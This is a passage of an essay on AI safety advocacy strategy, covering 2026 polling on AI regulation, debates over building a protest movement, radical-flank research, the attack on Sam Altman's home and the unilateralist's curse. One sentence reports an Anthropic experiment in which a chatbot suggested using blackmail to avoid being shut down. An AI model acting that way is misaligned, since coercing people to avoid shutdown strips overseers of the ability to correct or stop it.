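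Most voters in both parties still support regulating AI. In May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought protecting the public should come before promoting innovation (Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026)). In October, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, and the overall share had risen six points since December (Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That rise would have been less likely if campaigns had been driving Republicans away from regulation.

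The gap grows when pollsters ask about something more specific. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. A Quinnipiac poll found that 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans would oppose a data centre in their community (WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026)). Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. A campaign for a treaty may therefore find that general support for "safeguards" disappears once voters hear what the safeguard is.

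It is also unclear whether voters favor either party on AI. In a March NBC News poll, 20% trusted Republicans more on AI and 19% trusted Democrats more, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. But an October AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. The pollsters may have asked the question differently, so the three results don't reliably show a trend.

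Safety campaigners probably did little to cause the partisan shift so far. Among Democrats, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while Republicans' views hardly moved. Democrats also drove much of the increase in worry about AI's effect on the environment, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. Neither jobs nor the environment is the main concern of people who fear superintelligence. Trump's enthusiasm for AI is a simpler explanation for the fall in concern among conservative Republicans, who have reason to trust a technology their president promotes.

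Campaigners could still be drawn into the quarrel. Democratic candidates in several states ran against the AI industry and won. Representative Casar, co-sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Republicans who hear that AI safety helped defeat their colleagues may come to see it as a Democratic weapon.

The election also removed some Republicans who might have helped. Public First runs one arm for each party, and several of the Republicans it supported lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. One Republican it backed, Celeste Maloy of Utah, had already introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Members like her will help the cause more than another Democrat who already agrees.

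### Whether only votes move Congress

Events since 2024 can also support doing the opposite of what the critics advise. SB 1047 failed despite polite arguments and favourable polls, while angry calls from conservatives helped defeat the ban on state laws. By November, politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from data centres. On this view, Congress will act only when members fear losing their seats, so campaigners should want AI to become an election issue even if that provokes the industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending.

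Fear of voters probably matters more than the industry hoped. Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But fear of voters isn't the only thing that matters, because SB 53 became law before the midterms, after a governor had vetoed a stronger bill and then negotiated a weaker one. Electoral pressure also works much better for stopping laws than for passing them. Opponents of the 2025 ban had to win one vote in one chamber, while a federal safety law has to get through both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and past the president.

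Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made the same point about the 60 votes after the election. He has an interest in making regulation sound hopeless without his side's agreement, but he is right about the votes. Democrats won the House, and Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". A safety law will fail unless a good number of Republicans support it, even if fear of voters makes every Democrat do so. The same threshold protects state laws, since the industry also needs 60 Senate votes for an ordinary bill to pre-empt them.

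The industry's reaction is a poor reason for a worried voter to keep quiet, because most of it would have come anyway and one letter will not bring in another donor. The risk of a partisan fight is a better reason to think about who writes and what they say. A Republican voter who asks a Republican senator to protect the state's right to regulate AI is repeating what 17 Republican governors have already said, but the senator could easily ignore a letter that blames AI on Trump and his billionaire allies.

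## Whether campaigns cost the cause its credibility

Senators can also ignore a letter because of who else is writing to them. According to Leicht, people who worry about advanced AI have two political assets: much of the public broadly supports regulation, and respected experts share their concern. In September 2025 he argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that organising a mass movement would put both at risk. He meant a deliberate effort by funders and advocacy groups to find people with doubts about AI, teach them why it might be dangerous, and mobilise them whenever a law was at stake.

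### The case against building a movement

Leicht's most distinctive argument is about astroturfing, which means presenting an organised or paid campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Calls from 5,000 angry people matter to a politician because they suggest that many other voters are angry too. If a foundation paid organisers to find and coach the callers, the calls are much weaker evidence of that. Opponents who found out could then use the funding to dismiss everyone else who worries about AI, including people nobody had recruited.

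Leicht also expects people to judge experts by the behaviour of protesters. Few people know the arguments about AI risk in any detail, so a noisy protest may be the first they hear of it. Opponents would publicise every blunder, and could easily link protesters to researchers if the same donors funded both. He says AI safety's reputation has already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud.

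Other causes could also take over the movement. The arguments about losing control of AI are complicated, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those people want things that politicians can deliver and voters can see. Road-safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits and check each time whether fewer people die, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leaders would therefore struggle to keep the movement focused on that risk, and politicians could satisfy its members with laws that don't address the danger.

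Leicht would prefer small groups that each represent a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. A group like that can't move far from its subject, and its mistakes do little harm to AI safety researchers because few people connect the two.

### Whether the public should stay out of it

John Sherman, a former television producer who makes videos about AI risk, was furious. He told Leicht that no small group in San Francisco should decide who gets to talk about the greatest risk to their families, and that politicians would do nothing without public pressure. Leicht replied that he did not object to people getting involved, only to strategic movement-building.

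His argument therefore hardly applies to a voter who writes a letter unprompted. It applies a little more to someone who copies ControlAI's template, and most of all to the people who fund such campaigns. Sherman's appeal to rights doesn't settle what those funders should do, because people can have a right to say something that harms their own cause. But it is a good reason not to keep the public out altogether. If AI could kill everyone, a few experts shouldn't negotiate the response in private just because they understand the technology best.

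Experts can also lose credibility by working in private instead of building a movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, who named insularity as one of the field's biggest mistakes. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, said that outsiders have trouble trusting the field's stated motives when those motives tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking.

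Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, worries more about power than reputation. He expects Congress to pass AI laws in any case, and thinks the constituencies that organise will shape them. People who fear extinction but avoid politics would then have no say. Leicht's worry that other issues will crowd out extinction also matters less if extinction is already a low priority for the public. It ranked last among the public's AI concerns in a poll by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety.

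### Leicht's predictions a year later

Opponents have made the accusations Leicht expected. David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" fuelled by "unaccountable dark money". The field's funding makes such attacks easier, because two of its most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Opponents can therefore portray safety rules as a plot to help Anthropic.

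The damage is harder to find. Public support for AI regulation grew in 2026, and lawmakers distanced themselves from data centres, which they would have had less reason to do if they had come to see the public's concern as fake. The accusations clearly did not destroy that support, though it might have grown faster without them.

That may be because the mass movement Leicht feared hasn't appeared. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Most voters who turned against the industry were worried about other things. Their anger supports Leicht's view that nobody needed to manufacture public concern, but his warning about a large, well-funded movement is still mostly untested.

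Leicht's own example of genuine public anger, the campaign behind the 99–1 Senate vote, weakens his case because it was also organised, by conservative activists and a coalition of advocacy groups. Leicht says it kept its credibility because PauseAI's part was tiny compared with Bannon's. That may be right, but a television host who tells his viewers to call their senators is organising them too. He does it in public, and the callers really are conservative voters. So organisation alone doesn't make public anger look fake, and hidden sponsors or callers who don't really care are more likely to.

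The evidence on whether other causes would take over is mixed. In November voters approved limits on data centres almost everywhere these were on the ballot, but such limits do little about superintelligence. Sanders, on the other hand, has spent his career attacking the power of billionaires. He met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and seven months later he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. His older cause seems to have led him to take up the risk of extinction rather than distracted him from it.

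### Paying people to talk about AI

Safety groups now pay online creators to discuss AI, which is a useful case for deciding what counts as astroturfing. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show, SciShow, which got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

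Whether this is astroturfing depends on what viewers know about the sponsorship. An openly sponsored episode is advertising. Green has also since said that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so nobody could mistake him for a believer ControlAI had planted.

The Frame Fellowship, a harder case, supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their content dealt with AI's effects on society. Someone who follows a creator for book recommendations and suddenly sees videos about AI may assume that the creator simply became worried about it. That may be true, but the viewer should still know about the 60% rule, which a sentence in each video could explain.

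Campaigners also shouldn't present view counts as public opinion. The 1.8 million views mostly reflect Green's popularity. But a viewer's letter to their MP is as genuine as one from someone who learned about AI from a newspaper. Letters would be less genuine if a campaign sent them in the names of people who barely knew what they had agreed to.

Creators can also lose credibility by exaggerating, whether or not anyone pays them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but a congressional aide who looks it up and learns that it comes from a laboratory test may be slower to believe the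 next warning.

### When extremists help moderates

Leicht fears that protesters will discredit experts. This would be a negative radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme wing reduces support for its moderate wing, perhaps by making the whole movement look dangerous. The effect can also be positive, because extremists might make moderates look reasonable by comparison.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. The researchers randomly varied its aims and tactics. Some participants read that it wanted better conditions on farms, and others that it wanted to end all use of animals for food. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that its activists doused streets and delivery trucks with blood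 and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

The second experiment did the same for the climate movement, with 1,656 people. This time the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Response to the moderate group | Other group was peaceful | Other group used radical tactics |
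|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group in both experiments, among Republicans as well as Democrats. The effect was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation each time. If a random person who had read about the radical activists were paired with a random person who had read about the peaceful ones, the first would support the moderate group more strongly only about 54% of the time.

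In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them by about 0.95 of a point, four times as much as the moderates gained.

The group's aims, by contrast, had no clear effect on support for the moderates. This gives little reason to hope that demanding a ban on superintelligence will make audits look moderate, or to fear that it will make them look extreme. Radical aims did hurt the group that held them, cutting its support from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment. But ending all meat-eating is much less popular than stopping superintelligence, and most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superintelligence stopped until scientists agree it is safe.

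Other studies found partly similar results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read fake newspaper articles about protests. In Britain, 485 people read about a dispute over university catering, and a radical flank increased support for the moderates. When 455 Americans read about an anti-fracking movement, a radical flank instead reduced support for the radicals. Researchers also surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway in 2022. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, though a survey like this can't rule out other causes as well as an experiment can.

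In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Willer, Feinberg and a colleague also found that extreme protests made people identify less with the causes behind them, which ranged from animal rights to opposition to Trump. The results are compatible because people can turn against protesters while warming to a separate, more moderate group, though the moderates benefit only if the audience can tell the two groups apart.

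Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments made it easy to contrast the two groups. Participants read about both in quick succession, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same. The researchers say that opponents who linked the two could weaken or even reverse the benefit. Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help when it is clearly separate, but doubts that AI safety groups with the same donors can look separate enough. His doubt seems reasonable, and the experiments don't resolve it.

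### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes. He was carrying a document that threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint quoted in KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

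He had also joined the online forum of the campaign group PauseAI about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous" (Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026)). PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack at once. They were right to do so, and it also helped to separate them from the attacker in the public's mind.

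OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for the Molotov cocktail attack on CEO Sam Altman's home. Altman was more careful, writing in a blog post that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (quoted in FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*).

Lehane's accusation doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect. Within four months OpenAI had endorsed its employees' letter about slowing automated AI development, and in September Altman backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Public support for regulation didn't collapse either. The Hugging Face break-in probably explains much of this, so the attack may still have done some harm that later events hid. It could also have discouraged moderate people from joining campaign groups, which would not show up in polls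 on regulation. The radical flank research could not justify such violence, and even someone who cared only about results would gain little from an effect that small.

Campaigners should still ask whether talk of extinction makes violence more likely. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone might conclude that almost anything is permissible. Transformer argues that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives one might expect, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is only somewhat reassuring, because few climate activists believe that one company could kill everyone within a few years.

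A single suspect can't settle the matter, and this one's motive isn't clear. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were looking for a woman who might have helped him. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July a judge was still setting a date for his preliminary hearing and that new details had emerged about his mental health.

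Groups have more control over what their own staff say. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the labs shut down. People can warn of extinction without such language, and a letter to a representative is a good place to do it, since the writer is asking the government to act lawfully.

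### Whether extinction is the wrong opening

Some people who fear extinction think campaigners should talk about something else first, because the subject doesn't move most listeners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the danger and their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, so they want the cause to succeed.

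A larger trial had a similar result. In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest on its index, at 100, and extinction scored lowest, at 14. If the researchers set the top score to 100, extinction did not necessarily produce only 14% as much willingness to act. The ranking is still discouraging for anyone seeking signatures for a petition about extinction risk.

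But people who act because of one harm will want a law about that harm, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. The message that attracts the most supporters could therefore be a poor one for reducing existential risk. It might still work as an introduction if the campaigner goes on to explain the larger danger.

Other critics worry instead that talk of extinction is too persuasive and distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic risks, some about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then judged whether AI could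 cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

The catastrophic headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 of a point lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

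This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary people forget about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about credibility, because nobody in the experiments had to judge whether an advocate sounded like a crank. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but the main article analyses only participants' beliefs about risks. They did not study lawmakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that existential risk could draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms even if the public can worry about both.

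### The case for saying it plainly

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), by MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that hiding the worry that AI could kill everyone is useless at best and has probably done harm. Soares thinks that if campaigners seem ashamed of this belief, listeners will treat it as shameful. He describes a dinner at which he urged people to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning anyone gave was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

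Soares also thinks modest requests make large fears look insincere. He advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, to be much more explicit about extinction. In his view, people can tell something is wrong when a campaigner who expects everyone to die asks for annual safety reports. He noted that Ted Cruz and JD Vance criticised AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, which suggested to him that politicians hadn't understood what the danger was.

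A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both views. Cruz and Vance had no vote on the bill, and it required more than reports. Three months after Soares published his essay, Newsom signed the milder SB 53, which gives the friend's view some support. But a bill that passes because it requires little may not reduce the risk much.

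Soares's main evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his bluntly titled book with Yudkowsky. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. This is impressive for such an alarming book, but seven people are a small sample. He also reports that few of the celebrities he emailed replied and that most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress, the people most letter writers need to persuade, praised the book privately, but none would do so in public.

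Some of them, including Sanders, Casar and Ansari, have since become bolder. That fits Soares's prediction that society was ready to talk about extinction, though the break-in also gave them a reason to speak. A politician who mentions the fear of extinction no longer risks sounding completely alone, because enough voters now share it.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers, says in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most policymakers and ordinary people have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He says most AI policy groups behave as if people had heard the argument and needed persuading, so they worry too much about looking respectable. If he is right, campaigners who talk about a safer subject instead of extinction leave out what their listeners most need to learn.

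ControlAI's results in Britain support him, since nearly half of the uncommitted politicians it met signed a statement that mentions extinction. ControlAI had no comparison group that heard a milder message, but the results show that a group can talk plainly about extinction and still win politicians' support. Lawmakers who have heard of the risk and remain doubtful, though, will need better arguments rather than another introduction to it.

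The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. The survey evidence shows that warning of extinction is a weak way to mobilise large numbers of people, while Soares and Alfour mostly describe conversations with officials and other influential people. A constituent writing to a representative is also addressing an official, and doesn't need to appeal to thousands of strangers. Leading with jobs could even backfire if the representative supports a retraining scheme and considers the letter answered.

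Advocates can speak plainly without being rude or claiming certainty. In a note to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares suggests telling a senator that they don't have to agree with you, then stating your belief and offering to discuss the reasons. He warns people who think the danger is substantial against saying that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. Saying this misrepresents their view, and one commenter noted that many people have learned to ignore that kind of argument. Another commenter advised against treating the danger as obvious, because listeners who find the idea strange may feel they can't ask questions.

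A voter who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction can say so in a letter, even if Soares would give a much higher number. The voter can also mention worries about jobs, as long as the letter makes clear which danger the requested law is meant to address.

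## Whether to act when informed people disagree

Leicht and Soares both fear advanced AI and know more about AI policy than almost anyone who writes to a representative, but they disagree about whether public campaigns help. So a voter can't simply defer to the experts. She could rely on her own judgement, but if everyone did that, the people with the most mistaken judgements might do the most damage. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how this can happen even when everyone means well.

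### The most optimistic person decides

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an extremely powerful explosion. He told nobody at first, and other physicists may have kept quiet for similar reasons. After war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say his disclosure triggered Britain's bomb project, though Frisch and Peierls's memorandum probably mattered more. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. If several physicists could each reveal the idea, it would stay secret only until the one who saw the most reason to share it did so.

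Suppose a harmful act has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate of that value has a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone wrongly favours the act if her error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five people judge independently, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of them favours the act and goes ahead. With twenty people, that chance is 97%.

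If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of wrongly favouring the act, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

This is the unilateralist's curse. The average of the five estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines what happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The problem arises even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards acting.

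### Three remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They suggest three ways to do this.

People can share their evidence and reasons, which may resolve the disagreement. But this takes time, and they may not know who else is considering the same act. They may also still disagree afterwards. For example, much of the argument about AI campaigns has taken place in public, and Leicht and Soares still disagree.

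They can also defer to the group's judgement while keeping their own opinions. If the five people in the example took a majority vote, they would approve the harmful act only about 3% of the time. When a real vote is impractical, each can estimate the likely result. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that it is better to find out why others have not acted than just to copy them. They may have rejected the idea, but they may also have never thought of it or been unable to afford it.

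It isn't obvious who should vote, though. People who think campaigning is harmful tend not to start campaign groups, so a vote among the heads of those groups would favour campaigning. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem and consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect. A wider vote might also favour campaigning. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, mandatory safety standards for advanced AI beat every alternative offered. But voters who want the standards might be wrong about which campaign would achieve them.

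The last remedy is for each person to adjust her own estimate and act only if the benefit looks large. On the paper's assumptions, four people who can't communicate should each act only if they estimate the act's value at above 1, rather than above zero. For an act worth −1, this cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50% to 9%. However, it also creates a 6% chance that nobody does an act worth +1, which somebody would almost certainly have done with the threshold at zero.

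*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, explains why a careful person would make such an adjustment. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts. In that case, the others probably think the act is harmful, and their judgement is as good as hers, so she should hold back. But if they have all reasoned like this, their inaction reveals nothing about what they think, and she may as well trust her own judgement again. People who favour the act can escape this loop by acting only some of the time. For 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, and who are as concerned about wrongly acting as about wrongly holding back, the post calculates that someone who favours the act should go ahead with a probability of about 15%.

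By the post's formula, a harmful act would still happen about 43% of the time if each person were privately cautious, compared with 99% if everyone followed their first impression. A majority vote would approve it less than 2% of the time, so asking the others helps much more than private caution does.

All three remedies can stop good acts as well as bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the urge to conform already stop too many people from acting alone. Lone actors may look better in hindsight than they were, because people remember the ones who turned out to be right. But in Grace's account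 of AI safety in 2022, researchers felt that opposing AI companies would betray their friends, which does sound like too much restraint. It is harder to say the field has too much restraint in 2026, when donors pay for campaigns and hundreds of AI company employees sign open letters.

### Hunger strikes and letters

The model fits a provocative protest well. According to Transformer, Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week in 2025, partly because he had found an earlier protest too easy to ignore. He could do this without the agreement of researchers whose reputations it might affect. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, but that rule doesn't bind other groups. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of a different group, Stop AI. PauseAI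 still put out a statement condemning violence.

Launching a campaign also fits this pattern, especially if the campaign will introduce lawmakers to an idea. Its founders can go ahead even if most people who share their fear think the campaign is a mistake, and those people can't undo lawmakers' first impression.

The unilateralist's curse fits a constituent's message poorly, because the writer can't pass a law alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but points out that politics and other institutions already allow for individual error. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, because later stages exist to catch the side effects. Similarly, a bad law requested in a letter has to get past the representative, the rest of the legislature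 and everyone who writes in to object.

This protection applies to laws, which legislatures vote on, but not to side effects such as a warning that makes ministers want the technology or a clumsy campaign that makes researchers look foolish. Petitions also count only the people in favour. If a million people judged the harmful act in the example, about 160,000 would wrongly support it. Their signatures would be enough for a UK parliamentary committee to consider a debate, even though 84% of the people disagreed. Lawmakers would need to take into account how many people had not signed.

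Still, one more signature adds very little to any of these effects, and the usual problem with mass campaigns may be that too few people join. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (2025), a modelling paper, suggests that people who know exactly how little their own contribution matters may give up on voting or protesting, while some uncertainty can keep them involved. The paper assumes that collective efforts benefit everyone who joins, and critics dispute that this is true of AI campaigns. But if a campaign is worth supporting, low participation is more likely to harm it than one overconfident letter writer is.

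Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no defences. He gives future AI as an example because it is new, poorly regulated and could cause a rare but extreme disaster. His warning applies more strongly to AI developers than to voters. If several companies could each build superintelligence, the one most confident of controlling it might build it first, even if all the others thought it would kill everyone.

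A law that bound every company would prevent this, and Bostrom and colleagues include laws among their remedies. They also praise the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until scientists had jointly considered its dangers, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. Supporters of an AI pause can therefore say that they want a group decision rather than a unilateral one. That is a good reply to anyone who uses the curse to argue against pausing AI, but it doesn't excuse reckless tactics in pursuit of a group decision.

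### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 58% figure assumes that the five people make independent mistakes. People who worry about AI read many of the same essays and often know each other, so their errors probably overlap. The table shows how this changes the chance that the group carries out the harmful act from the example:

| Who decides | Independent errors | Errors half shared | Identical errors |
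|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five people can act | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| The five take a majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |

("Half shared" means that half the variance of each person's error comes from a source common to all five.)

Overlapping errors weaken the curse, because when five people think alike, it is less likely that one of them will be unusually optimistic. Overlapping errors also make deference less useful. If all five people make the same errors, a vote is no better than asking one of them.

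A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes an extreme case in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, and the other 10% follow many different gurus who all think he is wrong. The minority then contains more independent judgements than the majority. Judgements can also become less independent without a guru. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who see each other's choices as well as their own private evidence, so once some of them choose wrongly, the others become more likely to do the same.

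Something like this may have happened in AI safety. A newcomer who deferred to the field in 2021 would have concluded that trying to slow AI was hopeless. ChatGPT then gave people new evidence about how lawmakers would react, but many in the field had probably been relying on what their colleagues thought, since opinion changed so fast.

The same newcomer might now be told to campaign. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance among their top priorities. The post's author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of work, advises readers to discount the argument for that reason. The leaders surveyed were connected with a single summit, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answers from people who had never met. It is also little help in judging whether any particular campaign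 is wise.

Someone deciding whether to defer should ask critics for their reasons as well as their conclusions. If ten people oppose a campaign because they all read Leicht's essay, their opposition is little more evidence against it than Leicht's alone. It is more worrying if a lobbyist, a pollster and a former minister expect trouble for different reasons.

### One objector

The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an act. Suppose an act has a true value of +1 and any one of five people can block it. Each wrongly opposes it about 16% of the time, so there is a 58% chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* makes the same point about online forums. A reviewer who can censor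 a risky post when all the other reviewers think it is fine acts alone, just as the author does by publishing it.

A coalition of AI safety groups that lets every member veto its public statements would have this problem, and so would a campaign with only one possible donor. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that a veto matters much less if others can go ahead without the objector.

Alfour recalls that many policy experts objected to ControlAI's subject matter before its campaign began. None of them could stop the campaign, and 125 British parliamentarians went on to sign its statement. If each expert had held a veto, those politicians would probably never have been asked to sign. Whether that would have been a loss depends on what the signatures achieve. One commenter on Alfour's post didn't accept signatures and briefings as evidence that the approach works, and wanted to see many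 of these politicians make AI takeover one of their core issues.

### The right to speak first

Many people would say that this discussion asks too much of a voter. Trazzi told Transformer that "you have a voice in our democracy to let your representatives know". Democracies don't make citizens prove that a vote or a letter will do good, and the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government without that condition. Nobody could meet it, and if people tried to enforce it, companies would keep lobbying while worried voters looked for proof.

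The right also has a practical justification. A representative who wants to know what voters think needs them to report their own views. If they all wrote what they believed the experts wanted, a thousand letters would contain hardly more information than one. If only people who were certain of doing good wrote, the representative would hear mostly from the overconfident, which would bring back the curse. A voter who writes that she is worried about extinction and unsure about a ban gives accurate information about one constituent's views, even if she is wrong about AI.

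Bostrom and colleagues sum up their case for deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". A letter is partly an action, since it asks for something, but it is mostly a way of telling a decision-maker what one thinks. Deference therefore makes more sense for someone about to make the decision than for someone writing a letter about it.

So a citizen has the right to write to her representative about AI without first persuading Leicht, and he agrees that she does. But that doesn't mean she should write, and it doesn't settle which law she should ask for. If she thinks a ban would drive AI development somewhere more dangerous, her right to demand one is no reason to do so.

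The right is also a weaker defence for people who act on behalf of others. A campaign founder who claims to speak for everyone worried about AI is using their reputation as well as her own voice, and they could reasonably expect her to ask them first. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* warns that a mistake does more harm when the problem is more important, fewer others are working on it, and the person making it has more influence. The founder and a voter face the same problem, but the founder has much more influence, so she should consult people who are likely to disagree and take it seriously if most of them independently expect harm. For the voter, reading one good critic before writing is probably enough.

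## How to weigh a chance of harm against a chance of benefit

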